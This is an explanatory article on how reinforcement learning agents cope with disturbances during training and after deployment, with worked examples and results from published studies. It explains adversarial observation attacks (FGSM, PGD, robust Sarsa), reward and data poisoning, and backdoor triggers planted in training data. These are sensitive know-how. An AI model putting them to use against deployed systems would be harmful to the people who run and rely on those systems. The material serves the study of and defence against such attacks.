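# Training-time and testing-time robustness in reinforcement learning

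## What can disturb a reinforcement learning agent, and when?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Engineers have used it to play games, control robots, manage energy systems and shape the behaviour of large language models. The basic theory assumes that the agent observes its surroundings accurately, that its commands take effect as issued, and that it is used in the same environment in which it learned. Real machines seldom meet all of these conditions, because sensors drift, motors slip, and someone may deliberately tamper with the data.

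A disturbance is any departure from the intended observations, actions, rewards or dynamics, whatever its cause. It can occur during training, after training, or both. Training-time robustness is the ability to learn well despite disturbances, and testing-time robustness is the ability of a trained agent to keep performing well under them, though researchers do not all distinguish the two in the same way.

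### A robot that collects cans

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a textbook chapter by Sutton and Barto, has a simple example that illustrates most of the vocabulary. A mobile robot collects empty soda cans in an office and runs on a rechargeable battery. Its *state* is its situation, which the example reduces to the battery's charge level, high or low. Its *actions* are to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or return to its charger. The *reward* is a number that follows each action. The robot gets one point per can, and minus three whenever the battery dies and somebody has to rescue it. A *transition* is one step from a state, through an action and a reward, to the next state.

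The transitions are partly random. A search that starts with a high battery leaves it high with probability α and low otherwise. A search that starts with a low battery leaves it low with probability β; otherwise the battery dies, the robot loses three points, and the rescuers recharge it. The states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the present state contains all the information about the past that affects the future.

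A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. "Search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low" is a policy. The agent's aim is to find the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of rewards from now on, in which a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the later ones:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

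The following numbers are invented but will be useful later. A search brings in two cans on average and a wait brings in one, with α = 0.8, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. With these values, the best policy is the one just quoted. Its expected return from a high battery, V(high), is about 16.9, found by solving V(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [0.8 V(high) + 0.2 V(low)] with V(low) = 0.9 V(high).

So far the robot has known its charge level, but a real robot has only a gauge to measure it. The gauge's reading is an *observation*, which may differ from the state. In Murphy's general model, the observation depends on the hidden state of the world and on random observation noise. It may also be partial, as when an agent in a maze sees only the stretch of corridor in front of it. An MDP with such observations is called a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. Sutton and Barto usually count a robot's sensors and motors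 as part of its environment, so a broken gauge is a disturbance from outside the agent, just as a slippery floor is.

### Learning, and running a frozen policy

In modern systems the policy usually comes out of a neural network, and learning means changing the network's parameters. Many algorithms do this through Q-values. Q(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. After each transition to a new state s′, the algorithm moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards a target:

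r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

The agent computes its learning target from the rewards and observations it receives, so a false reward changes the target directly. A false observation corrupts two transitions, as the next state s′ in one and the current state s in the following one. Many algorithms also store old transitions in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly, so one false reward or observation can affect many updates.

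A frozen policy maps observations to actions using parameters that stay fixed after deployment. A bad sensor reading can still cause an action with lasting results, such as driving a robot off a ledge, but it does not change the policy, which works again once the sensor is repaired. If the agent is still learning, the bad reading can also change its parameters, and the error may remain there after the repair.

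The can robot and the update above are both examples of *online* reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts, sees the result and learns from it. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset that an earlier policy collected, without interacting with the environment. As Murphy points out, such an agent cannot try actions that are missing from the dataset, so it cannot check its guesses about what they would have done. If a temporary fault corrupts an online learner's data, later data may outweigh the bad stretch, but an offline learner receives no new data. On the other hand, engineers can inspect and clean a fixed dataset before training starts, which is harder to do with data that arrive while a robot is moving. Some systems train offline first and then fine-tune online.

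Four algorithms recur in the experiments on robustness. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a neural network to estimate Q-values and picks the action with the highest estimate, which suits tasks with a limited set of actions. C51, a distributional method, divides the range of possible returns into bins and learns a probability for each, whereas DQN learns only the average return. PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy directly and limits how far a single update can move it. SAC (soft actor-critic) trains a policy alongside a network that estimates Q-values and adds a bonus for randomness in the choice of actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) groups DQN and C51 with the value-based methods, and PPO and SAC with the actor-critic methods, which train a policy together with a second network that evaluates it.

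### One step of interaction

A notation that keeps the points of entry apart comes from Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, a benchmark of more than sixty simulated tasks. They add "disruptors" to the MDP and name the result a Disrupted-MDP:

M_dis = (S, A, T, P, r, Dₛ, Dᵣ, Dₐ)

Here S and A are the sets of states and actions, and T is the number of steps. P and r are the actual transition probabilities and reward function, which may differ from the nominal P⁰ and r⁰ that the designers had in mind. Each D is a function that alters a signal on its way to or from the agent.

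At each step, the environment produces the true state sₜ and the true reward rₜ. The observation-disruptor turns them into s̃ₜ = Dₛ(sₜ) and r̃ₜ = Dᵣ(rₜ), and the agent receives only these altered versions. The agent draws an action aₜ from its policy π(· | s̃ₜ). The action-disruptor changes that action to ãₜ = Dₐ(aₜ), which the environment executes. The next state is drawn from P(· | sₜ, ãₜ), so it depends on the *true* state and the *altered* action. For example, a battery gauge that wrongly reads "high" doesn't change the battery's actual charge, and the error affects the environment only through the robot's next actions.

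| Where disturbance enters | Notation | On the can robot | Can it change what a frozen policy does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed state | s̃ₜ = Dₛ(sₜ) | The gauge reads "high" on a low battery | Yes |
| Observed reward | r̃ₜ = Dᵣ(rₜ) | The can counter adds a can that is not there | No, unless the policy takes rewards as an input |
| Executed action | ãₜ = Dₐ(aₜ) | The robot sets out to search and a wheel jams | Yes, the executed action differs from the chosen one |
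| Dynamics | P in place of P⁰ | An ageing battery runs down faster, so α falls | Only through the states it leads to |

The second row shows why corrupted rewards are almost entirely a training problem. A frozen policy usually doesn't take the reward as input, so a false reward cannot affect its actions. During learning, the same false reward can teach the robot to stay in front of a faulty counter. Gu and colleagues define the agent's goal by the true reward for the executed action, r(sₜ, ãₜ), rather than the observed reward, since an agent can do well on the observed reward and badly on the true one.

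Surveys of attacks list much the same points of entry, but add the policy itself. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, name the environment, observations, rewards, actions, and the policy as targets. The Disrupted-MDP does not cover attacks on the policy by someone who can overwrite the network's parameters, because its disruptors alter only the signals and the world. It does cover other agents, since an opponent is part of the dynamics from a player's point of view. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes earlier attacks of this kind in two-player games, where an opponent with an adversarial policy easily beat a well-trained player.

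Disturbances also differ in when they occur. The software of Gu and colleagues lets an experimenter apply a disruptor at every step, at intervals or once per episode, either during training or only in testing. Security researchers call a deliberate disturbance *poisoning* if it targets the data, rewards or environment from which an agent learns, and *evasion* if it targets the inputs of an agent that has already finished training.

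### Noise and attack

Noise is a disturbance that nobody chose, such as sensor error, while an attack is chosen to make the agent do badly. The can robot shows how much this difference can matter. Under the policy with an expected return of 16.9, a gauge that gives the wrong reading at random one time in ten lowers the expected return to about 15.3. When a full battery reads "low", for example, the robot drives home needlessly and earns nothing on that step. If the gauge sticks on "high", the robot repeatedly searches until its battery dies, and the return is about 13.8. If the gauge always reads "low", the robot never leaves its base and the return is zero. A fault could produce any of these errors, but an attacker who knows the policy will choose the last one because it lowers the return most.

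This is why describing the sensor is not enough to describe an attack. A POMDP fixes in advance how probable each observation is in each state, but an attacker looks at the policy first, and the most damaging observation may change if the policy does. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this argument to justify a separate model, the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP), in which an adversary alters what the agent observes but not the true state.

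Zhang and colleagues also use their adversary to represent the worst error that a sensor could make. In their example, a car plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position and hits a wall. If a frozen policy holds up against the worst error within some limit, it holds up against every milder error within the same limit. This standard is pessimistic, since real sensor errors are not chosen to do the most harm. Partly for that reason, *Exploring the Training Robustness of Distributional Reinforcement Learning against Noisy State Observations* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) includes both random and adversarial errors in one model. A robot's position and velocity sensors also make ordinary measurement errors, both during training and afterwards.

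### How large a disturbance?

An attacker who could replace any observation with any other would make the problem trivial, so researchers set a limit. The usual one is the *perturbation budget*, ε. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, write it as a condition on the distance between the true input x and the altered input x′:

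‖x − x′‖ₚ ≤ ε

The points x′ that satisfy this form a ball of radius ε around the true observation. The subscript p sets how distance is measured. With p = 2 it is ordinary straight-line distance. With p = ∞ it is the largest change to any single number in the observation, so every pixel of a camera image may shift by up to ε at once. Small budgets do harm near the points where a policy switches from one action to another. Suppose the can robot's gauge reads from 0 to 1 and its policy is to recharge below 0.30. At a true charge of 0.28, a budget of ε = 0.05 allows a reading of 0.33, and the robot keeps searching. At a true charge of 0.15, the same budget allows a reading of at most 0.20, and the robot still recharges.

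Those points are hard to see in a neural network, so attackers use the network's gradients to find them. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the direction in which a small change to the observation would most increase a chosen measure of harm, such as the error in the agent's decision, and takes a single step of the permitted size in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, recomputes the direction each time, and moves the observation back into the ball of permitted observations whenever a step leaves it.

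In their basic form, both methods require access to the network. They find a bad point in the ball, but not necessarily the worst one, so a policy that withstands FGSM may still fail against a more thorough search. These attacks also search for the input that most disrupts the current decision, which is not always the one that most reduces return over a whole episode.

A budget that caps the size of a disturbance describes ordinary noise poorly. The benchmark by Gu and colleagues offers both uniform noise, which has fixed bounds, and Gaussian noise, which has none. When a single sensor reading has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, about one error in three is larger than 0.1. A policy that performs perfectly inside a ball of radius 0.1 would therefore often receive readings from outside it.

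## What do training-time and testing-time robustness mean?

Researchers distinguish training-time from testing-time robustness in two main ways. Some classify experiments by when the disturbance reaches the agent. Others classify them by whether the disturbance corrupts the data the agent learns from or the inputs to a finished policy. As a result, two papers can both report on training-time robustness for agents tested in opposite conditions.

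### Sorting by when the disturbance occurs

Sun and colleagues distinguish training robustness from testing robustness by when the agent encounters noise. They point out that earlier methods for coping with noisy observations, such as the SA-MDP of Zhang and colleagues, assumed that the agent sees clean states during training and noisy ones only in the test environment. With a real sensor, observations may be noisy during training too. Sun and colleagues define training robustness as the ability to learn while the observations are wrong.

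Their model, the state-noisy MDP (SN-MDP), adds a noise mechanism to an ordinary MDP:

N(v(s) | s)

This is the probability that the agent observes v(s) when the true state is s. Random sensor error spreads the probability over several observations. An adversary puts all of it on whichever observation in a permitted set B(s) lowers the return most. As in the SA-MDP, only the observation changes, so the rewards are not corrupted.

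To measure training robustness, Sun and colleagues train an algorithm with noise and without it, then compare the results:

robustness ratio = final average return with noise ÷ final average return without noise

The noise stays on throughout, so the first figure is the agent's return while its observations are still wrong. A ratio of 50% means that an agent trained with noise ends up with half the return it would have reached without it. The ratio does not measure how well that agent would do if someone replaced the faulty sensor.

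Gu and colleagues also sort by when the disruptor acts, but their labels are easy to misread. In their *in-training* setting, it acts during both training and testing. In their *post-training* setting, it acts only during testing. Neither label covers an agent that trains under disturbance and then runs without it. Gu and colleagues associate the in-training setting with robotics, where engineers add noise to a simulator so that the policy will work on the real machine despite the differences between the two, known as the sim-to-real gap.

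*Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) defines robustness as the ability to keep functioning under attack and resilience as the ability to recover from one. The paper's experiments used DQN agents playing the video games Breakout and Pong. In one test, the attack began when the agent had almost finished learning, and the attacker altered each frame with a fixed probability. The agent could still adjust its policy during the attack, so it could lose its skill and then regain it. In a separate test, the attacker altered every frame given to a trained policy. A frozen policy may be robust by this definition, but it cannot recover by adjusting itself.

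### Sorting by what the disturbance corrupts

Offline reinforcement learning has a natural boundary between training and testing, because the dataset is complete before training starts. In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) describe testing-time robustness as learning from clean data and then defending against attacks during evaluation. They instead study datasets with errors in the states, actions, rewards or next states, training agents on the corrupted data and testing them in a clean environment. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, keep the noise during testing.

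A clean test makes sense when the source of the errors is gone after training. Yang and colleagues give the example of people who rate a language model's answers and sometimes reward harmful ones, by mistake or on purpose. Those raters are absent when the trained model answers its users. A worn camera on a robot, however, keeps producing errors after deployment.

In *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024) make a similar division, but their testing-time category is broader. They define training-time robustness as training well on corrupted datasets, and testing-time robustness as handling any discrepancy between the training and deployment environments. For a robot, this could be a disturbed sensor, a floor with different friction or a failing motor.

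This definition does not require clean training. If a sensor has the same noise during training and deployment, there is no discrepancy, so coping with the noise is not a matter of testing-time robustness. Repairing a faulty sensor after the agent has trained with it, however, does create a discrepancy.

Security researchers classify attacks by when they occur and what they target. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides a model's life cycle into a training stage and a deployment stage, in which the model handles new data. It places evasion attacks in the deployment stage and poisoning attacks in the training stage, where an attacker may insert or modify training samples (data poisoning) or take control of the model's parameters (model poisoning).

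Backdoor attacks involve both training and testing. The attacker plants a pattern in the training data and presents the same pattern after deployment. For example, a camera-guided robot could learn to halt whenever a certain sticker is in view and behave normally otherwise. According to Vassilev and colleagues, these are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and testing data. Their taxonomy leaves out failures without an attacker, such as a worn-out sensor.

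Papers define "poisoning" differently. *The Faults in Our π\*s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018), an early survey of security in reinforcement learning, divides tampering with a learner's stored experience into injection, which adds transitions, and modification, which changes real ones. It counts falsified observations during training as modification. It also notes that a hijacked motor corrupts the stored experience, because the recorded action is not the one that took place. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) uses a narrower meaning. It equates testing-time attacks with evasion, but reserves "poisoning" for attacks that change the reward or state itself, and puts falsified observations during training in a separate class. The meaning of a claim that an algorithm resists poisoning therefore depends on what the attack altered.

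The attacker's aims may also depend on the stage. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) describes training-time attackers who lower the agent's total reward or raise a reward of their own choosing. At testing time, an attacker may instead lure the agent into a particular state or change its choice of action.

### Four combinations of training and testing

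Most of these definitions fit into a two-by-two table, with clean or disturbed training on one axis and clean or disturbed testing on the other. An agent trained without disturbance is *clean-trained*, and the return any agent earns without disturbance is its *clean performance*.

| | Clean testing | Disturbed testing |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean training** | The ordinary way to measure clean performance | Testing-time robustness as Yang and colleagues define it; the post-training setting of Gu and colleagues; evasion; the usual case of the mismatch that Ayabe and colleagues describe |
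| **Disturbed training** | Learning from corrupted datasets, as Yang and colleagues test it; reward poisoning, as Xu, Zeng and Singh measure it | Training robustness as Sun and colleagues measure it; the in-training setting of Gu and colleagues; backdoor attacks |

Xu, Zeng and Singh's work belongs in the lower left because they measure an attack's success by the learned policy's return in the original environment, with its true rewards. They want to know how bad a policy the false rewards produced during training, and false rewards during the test would distort that measurement.

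The lower right of the table holds a mixture, because the disturbance in training need not resemble the one in testing. Sun and colleagues use the same kind of noise in both. In one experiment in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) train agents on data with random errors in the states, actions and rewards, then disturb only the observations during testing. RORL, an earlier offline method designed for disturbed observations at testing time, failed on these tasks because the training data were corrupted. A good result in the upper right of the table may thus depend on clean training.

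### A sensor that reports left or right

An invented example shows how much the four combinations can differ. A reward is on the left or the right with equal probability. The agent cannot see where the reward is, but a sensor reports a side. The agent can move to the reported side, move to the other side, or stop. It earns +1 for moving to the side with the reward, −1 for moving to the wrong side, and 0.5 for stopping.

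If the sensor errs with probability e, following it earns on average

(1 − e) × 1 + e × (−1) = 1 − 2e

Following the sensor's report is better than stopping when 1 − 2e is greater than 0.5, so when the error rate e is below 25%. Doing the opposite of the report earns 2e − 1, which is better than stopping when the error rate is above 75%. An agent that receives true rewards and has enough trials will learn whichever choice earns the most reward under its training conditions.

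| Sensor during training | What the agent learns | Return with an accurate sensor | Return with 30% error | Return with a sensor that is always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always accurate | Follow | 1 | 0.4 | −1 |
| Wrong 10% of the time | Follow | 1 | 0.4 | −1 |
| Wrong 30% of the time | Stop | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always wrong | Do the opposite | −1 | −0.4 | 1 |

The agent trained with 30% error earns 0.5 in every column. If testing-time robustness means keeping one's return under disturbance, this agent is perfectly robust, because it ignores the sensor and stops. It earns half as much as the clean-trained agent when the sensor is accurate, and only 0.1 more (0.5 against 0.4) when the sensor has 30% error. If the sensor alternates between these two conditions, the agent trained with 30% error earns more on average only when the periods with error take up more than five-sixths of the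 time.

The agent trained with 10% error learned the same policy as the one trained without error. The error was too small to change the best choice, so training with it gave no protection against larger errors. Knowing that an agent trained with noise therefore helps little in predicting its behavior unless we also know how much noise there was.

The definitions conflict in the bottom row. The agent has learned to invert the sensor's reports and earns a full return of 1 as long as the sensor stays wrong. Sun and colleagues' ratio would be 1 ÷ 1, or 100%. In the clean test that Yang and colleagues use, the agent would earn −1, the lowest return possible. Both measurements are correct, but a buyer who read only the ratio might install this agent on a machine with a working sensor, where it would do badly.

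### Who disturbs the training?

The table of four combinations leaves out the cause of the disturbance. A disturbance during training may be unintended noise, an attack, or a *deliberate perturbation*, meaning one that the designers add to prepare the agent for deployment.

Unlike victims of noise or an attack, designers who deliberately perturb training know the true values, can set the size of the perturbation, and can reduce it if the agent stops learning. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) describes two common methods. Domain randomization varies features of the training environment, such as friction, and adversarial training exposes the policy to perturbations chosen to do harm. The study is about robots whose actions are disturbed at execution time, so the purpose of its training is testing-time robustness.

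Training data does not always show whether it was altered to attack an agent or to make it more robust. Zhang and colleagues note that one simple form of adversarial training puts deliberately falsified states into the agent's replay buffer. An attacker with access to the buffer might do the same. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) separates such cases by their goal. It compares "policy teaching", in which someone alters an agent's rewards to steer what it learns, to data poisoning and calls it a training-time attack. Its own method also trains the agent against an adversary, but it does so to make the agent withstand attacks at test time.

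That paper also warns that some researchers use "robust reinforcement learning" for a different model, the robust MDP, in which the environment's transition probabilities are uncertain. Ayabe and colleagues explain that the designer of a robust MDP specifies a set of possible transition models and looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance across them. Such a policy may cope with a slippery floor, which changes the transitions, but still fail when a camera gives it wrong observations.

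One of Ayabe and colleagues' own experiments can carry two labels. They disturb the joint torques of simulated walking robots with the formula

a′ₜ = aₜ + δ ⊙ aₜ

where aₜ is the list of torques that the policy has chosen and ⊙ multiplies the lists element by element. If the entry of δ for one joint is −0.2, that joint receives 20% less torque than intended. They then train agents on datasets containing such perturbed actions and test whether this helps when the actions are perturbed in use. Their definition of training-time robustness includes datasets altered by "intentional data augmentation", so the training falls under it. What they measure, and what they call the result, is testing-time robustness.

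Gu and colleagues' experiments with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, can be interpreted in even more ways. In one of them, PPO controls the robot while Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 disturbs its observations during both training and testing. Gu and colleagues classify this as in-training evaluation, and it fits Sun and colleagues' idea of training robustness. An engineer who plans to install a noisy sensor could regard the training noise as a deliberate perturbation and the test as a trial of deployment conditions. The experiment would fall outside the NIST taxonomy because there is no attacker. The returns would be the same under each interpretation, but the engineer would also want to know how an agent trained without the noise performs with the same sensor, to see whether adding the noise was worthwhile.

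### What each kind assumes

Each kind of robustness depends on something being reliable. The assumptions vary from study to study, but the usual ones are these:

| | Training-time robustness | Testing-time robustness |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean states** | Missing or corrupted during learning; often available again in offline tests | Usually available throughout training |
| **True rewards** | Available in the SN-MDP; unavailable if the reward signal or the dataset's rewards are corrupted | Available in training; a frozen policy seldom needs them, but evaluators need them to score it |
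| **A known perturbation set** | Sometimes; some theory limits the total corruption instead | Usually, as a perturbation budget ε |
| **Further learning** | Yes, until training ends | No, the policy is frozen |

A limit on corruption can apply to the whole dataset rather than to each input. Yang and colleagues write ζ for the total corruption in a dataset of N transitions. For one widely used offline algorithm, they prove that the part of the error due to corruption is at most proportional to √(ζ/N). This term shrinks to zero as the dataset grows, provided that ζ grows more slowly than N. A few damaged files in a growing archive would meet this condition, but a sensor that corrupts a constant share of its readings by a constant amount would not, because ζ then grows in proportion to N. The paper's main experiments corrupt 30% of the data, and at a fixed rate like that, the theorem does not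 guarantee that more data would remove the harm.

The assumption of true rewards is easy to overlook because it often fails together with the assumption of clean states. In Behzadan and Munir's 2017 work, the attacker could change a game's pixels but not its score, so the agent still received correct feedback about its mistakes. A robot may have no score that is independent of its observations. Behzadan and Munir's 2018 survey describes an autonomous vehicle whose reward depends on its GPS-measured distance from a destination. Falsifying the GPS signal changes both the vehicle's observed position and its reward.

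In the left-or-right example, suppose the training program calculates the reward by comparing the agent's move with the sensor's report. Following the sensor then appears to earn 1 every time, whatever the error rate. With 30% error the true return is 0.4, but the score in the training log is perfect, so the agent has no reason to learn to stop. It ends up with the same policy as the clean-trained agent. This does no harm if the deployed sensor is accurate, but if the sensor has the same 30% error, the agent earns less than it could have, and the loss can't be predicted from the training log.

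Further learning can undo some mistakes if the rewards are accurate. For example, the agent that learned to do the opposite of an always-wrong sensor will start earning −1 once a technician repairs the sensor. If its policy is frozen, these losses will continue, but if it is still learning, they will soon push it towards following the sensor. The agent that learned to stop earns 0.5 before and after the repair, so nothing in its experience shows that the sensor now works. It will miss the higher return unless it sometimes tries following the sensor again.

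Training and testing also overlap in systems that continue to learn while in use. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) studies agents that learn first from a dataset and then from live interaction. In its main experiments, the corruption rate is 30% in the offline phase and 50% in the online phase. The online phase resembles deployment because the agent acts in its environment, but it is still part of training because the policy continues to change.

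## What happens when a clean-trained agent meets disturbance after training?

Changes too small for a person to see can take a clean-trained agent from a perfect score to the worst possible one. Zhang and colleagues trained DQN agents on four Atari video games, then attacked the frames the frozen policies received. Each pixel could change by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, the smallest step in an 8-bit image. The attacker used ten steps of PGD to search for the most harmful changes.

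| Game | Return without attack | Return under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −21 |
| Freeway | 34 | 0 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 | 56 |
| RoadRunner | 45,534 | 0 |

Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21, so the agent went from winning every point to losing every point.

### Why small changes do so much harm

An attack does more harm than random noise of the same size partly because the policy has so many inputs. Suppose, as a simplification, that a policy scores an action by multiplying each pixel by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. An 84 by 84 frame has 7,056 pixels. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 1/255 in the direction that lowers the score, the total falls by about 0.28. If each shift goes up or down at random, most cancel out and the total typically changes by only about 0.003. When the scores of the two best actions differ by 0.1, the attack changes the agent's choice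 and the random noise almost never does. Real networks are more complicated, but many behave roughly like a weighted sum under such small changes, which is why attacks that follow the gradient work.

Clean training does not prevent this, because the agent never received the altered frames during training and its reward never depended on how it responded to them.

The other reason is that an agent's mistakes affect the rest of the episode. An image classifier that errs on 1% of its pictures still gets 99% right. A walking robot with a 1% chance of falling at each step lasts about 100 steps on average of a 1,000-step episode. Even a 0.1% chance cuts the average to about 630. A mistake that doesn't end the episode can still do harm, because it may take the agent to a state it seldom visited in training, where its next action is less reliable even if the observation is accurate. *Reward-Preserving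 Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this compounding as a difference from supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples.

Errors do not always compound, because a policy acts again at the next step and may correct its last mistake. Random errors also often cancel out, though an attacker can keep causing errors in the same direction.

### The first attacks on trained policies

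According to *RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library and benchmark for attacks and defences, Huang and colleagues were the first to demonstrate this weakness systematically. In 2017 they used FGSM to alter the observations of agents trained with DQN, and of agents trained with TRPO and A3C, which adjust the policy directly. All three did much worse, so the problem was not limited to methods based on Q-values.

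Other researchers soon made the attacks more selective. As Zhang and colleagues recount, Kos and Song used the agent's value estimates to guide their search for attacks. Lin and colleagues attacked only some time steps and planned a series of false observations to lure the agent into a chosen state. Behzadan and Munir attacked DQN agents without access to their networks, relying on the fact that inputs that fool one network tend to fool others.

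### The state-adversarial MDP

These experiments showed that harmful observations exist, but not how much harm the worst ones could do. The SA-MDP makes that question precise. It consists of

(S, A, B, R, p, γ)

All of these except B are parts of an ordinary MDP, with R for the rewards and p for the transition probabilities. For each true state s, B(s) is the set of observations the adversary may show the agent. The adversary is a function ν from states to states, with ν(s) in B(s). The agent draws its action from π(· | ν(s)), but the environment transitions from the true state s.

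Zhang and colleagues assume that ν depends only on the current state and does not change over time. This suits an attack on a frozen policy, which always reacts to the same false observation in the same way, whereas an agent that is still learning may come to react differently.

For a fixed policy π and a fixed adversary ν, the expected return from state s satisfies this Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that may follow it:

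Ṽ(s) = Σₐ π(a | ν(s)) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)]

The only change from the usual equation is that the policy receives ν(s) instead of s. π and ν together form a single policy that maps true states to actions, so ordinary methods can compute its value.

To find the worst adversary, replace ν(s) with the observation in B(s) that makes the right-hand side smallest:

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)]

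Finding the worst attack on a frozen agent is itself a reinforcement learning problem, with the attacker as the learner and the agent as part of the environment. The attacker's action is to choose an observation ŝ, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The probability that the next state is s′ is Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and the attacker's choice, so the attacker faces an ordinary MDP. When there are finitely many states, a worst adversary therefore always exists, it never needs to act at random, and a reinforcement learning algorithm can search for it. Zhang and colleagues prove that starting from arbitrary values and repeatedly applying the right-hand side converges to the true worst-case return, because the error shrinks by at least a factor of γ each time.

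In a small example, the can robot searches when its gauge reads "high" and recharges when it reads "low", and an attacker can make the gauge show either reading. The calculation starts with the values of both battery states at zero. With a high battery, a reading of "high" leads to a search worth 2 points and "low" leads to a needless trip home worth nothing, so the attacker shows "low". With a low battery, "low" leads to a recharge worth nothing, while "high" leads to a search that earns 2 points half the time and loses 3 the other half, an average of −0.5, so the attacker shows "high". Repeating the calculation gives a return of 0 from a high battery and about −0.91 from a low one, with the attacker inverting every reading.

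### Why there may be no best policy

Finding the worst adversary for a given policy is a well-behaved problem, but finding the best policy against its own worst adversary may have no solution. Zhang and colleagues show this with three states arranged in a ring, where the agent can stay or move to the next state. Moving earns 1 point in state 1, staying earns 1 point in states 2 and 3, and the other choices earn nothing. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary may show the agent any state in place of any other.

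Without an adversary, the best policy is to leave state 1 and stay in state 2, for a return of 100. The table gives each policy's return against its worst adversary.

| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in state 1, stay in states 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay or move with equal probability | 50 | 50 | 50 |

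The policy that was best on clean observations is now the worst, because the adversary can always show it a false state that leads it to choose the wrong action. The coin-flipping policy is unaffected because, like the agent that stopped in the left-or-right example, it ignores its observations.

In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one. That is not true here, because no deterministic policy matches the coin-flipping policy from all three states. The coin-flipping policy is not optimal either, since always staying earns twice as much from states 2 and 3. But to earn the full 100 from those states, the agent must stay whatever it observes, and then it can never leave state 1, so no policy is best from every starting state.

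This result depends on a strict definition of "optimal", under which a policy must do at least as well as every other policy in every state. A designer who knows that the agent always starts in state 2 can have it stay. The proof also covers only policies that act on the current observation, without memory of earlier ones.

Zhang and colleagues do prove a limit on how much a given policy can lose:

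largest loss over all states ≤ α × the largest D_TV(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ)), where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × the largest absolute reward

D_TV is the total variation distance, which measures how far the policy's action probabilities shift when the adversary shows ŝ instead of s. If no permitted observation changes those probabilities, the adversary can do no harm. The limit is numerically very loose, though. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is about 19,800, whereas no policy can lose more than 100, so the limit is informative only if the distance stays below about 0.005. It has been useful mainly for suggesting a training method that penalizes policies whose actions change sharply between neighbouring observations.

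### How much worse is an attack than noise?

Zhang and colleagues also trained PPO agents without disturbance to control three simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and Humanoid. They then disturbed the observations in several ways within the same perturbation budget. The "older attack" in the table uses the value estimates the agent learned during training.

| Robot | Budget ε | No disturbance | Random noise | Older attack | Strongest attack |
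|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 734 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 884 |

Random noise reduced Hopper's return by 8% and Walker2d's by 3%, while Humanoid's rose slightly, probably by chance. The strongest attacks reduced return by between 77% and 83%, a drop that testing with random noise would have given almost no reason to expect.

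A weak attack may not reveal that a policy is fragile. The Walker2d agent kept 99% of its return under the older attack and might have passed for robust. The strongest attack on it, robust Sarsa, runs the frozen policy and learns a new set of Q-values for it, with a penalty that stops those values from jumping when an action changes slightly. It then looks for the observation that leads the policy to the action with the lowest Q-value. The older attack failed because its value estimates were poor, so its failure is little evidence that the policy is robust.

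### What does an attacker need to know?

The attacks above use the policy's own network, but keeping the network secret offers limited protection. In Wu and colleagues' experiments in a strategy game, attacks designed for DQN also worked against A2C and PPO agents. Attacks designed for A2C also reduced the returns of other agents, though they had to strike more often.

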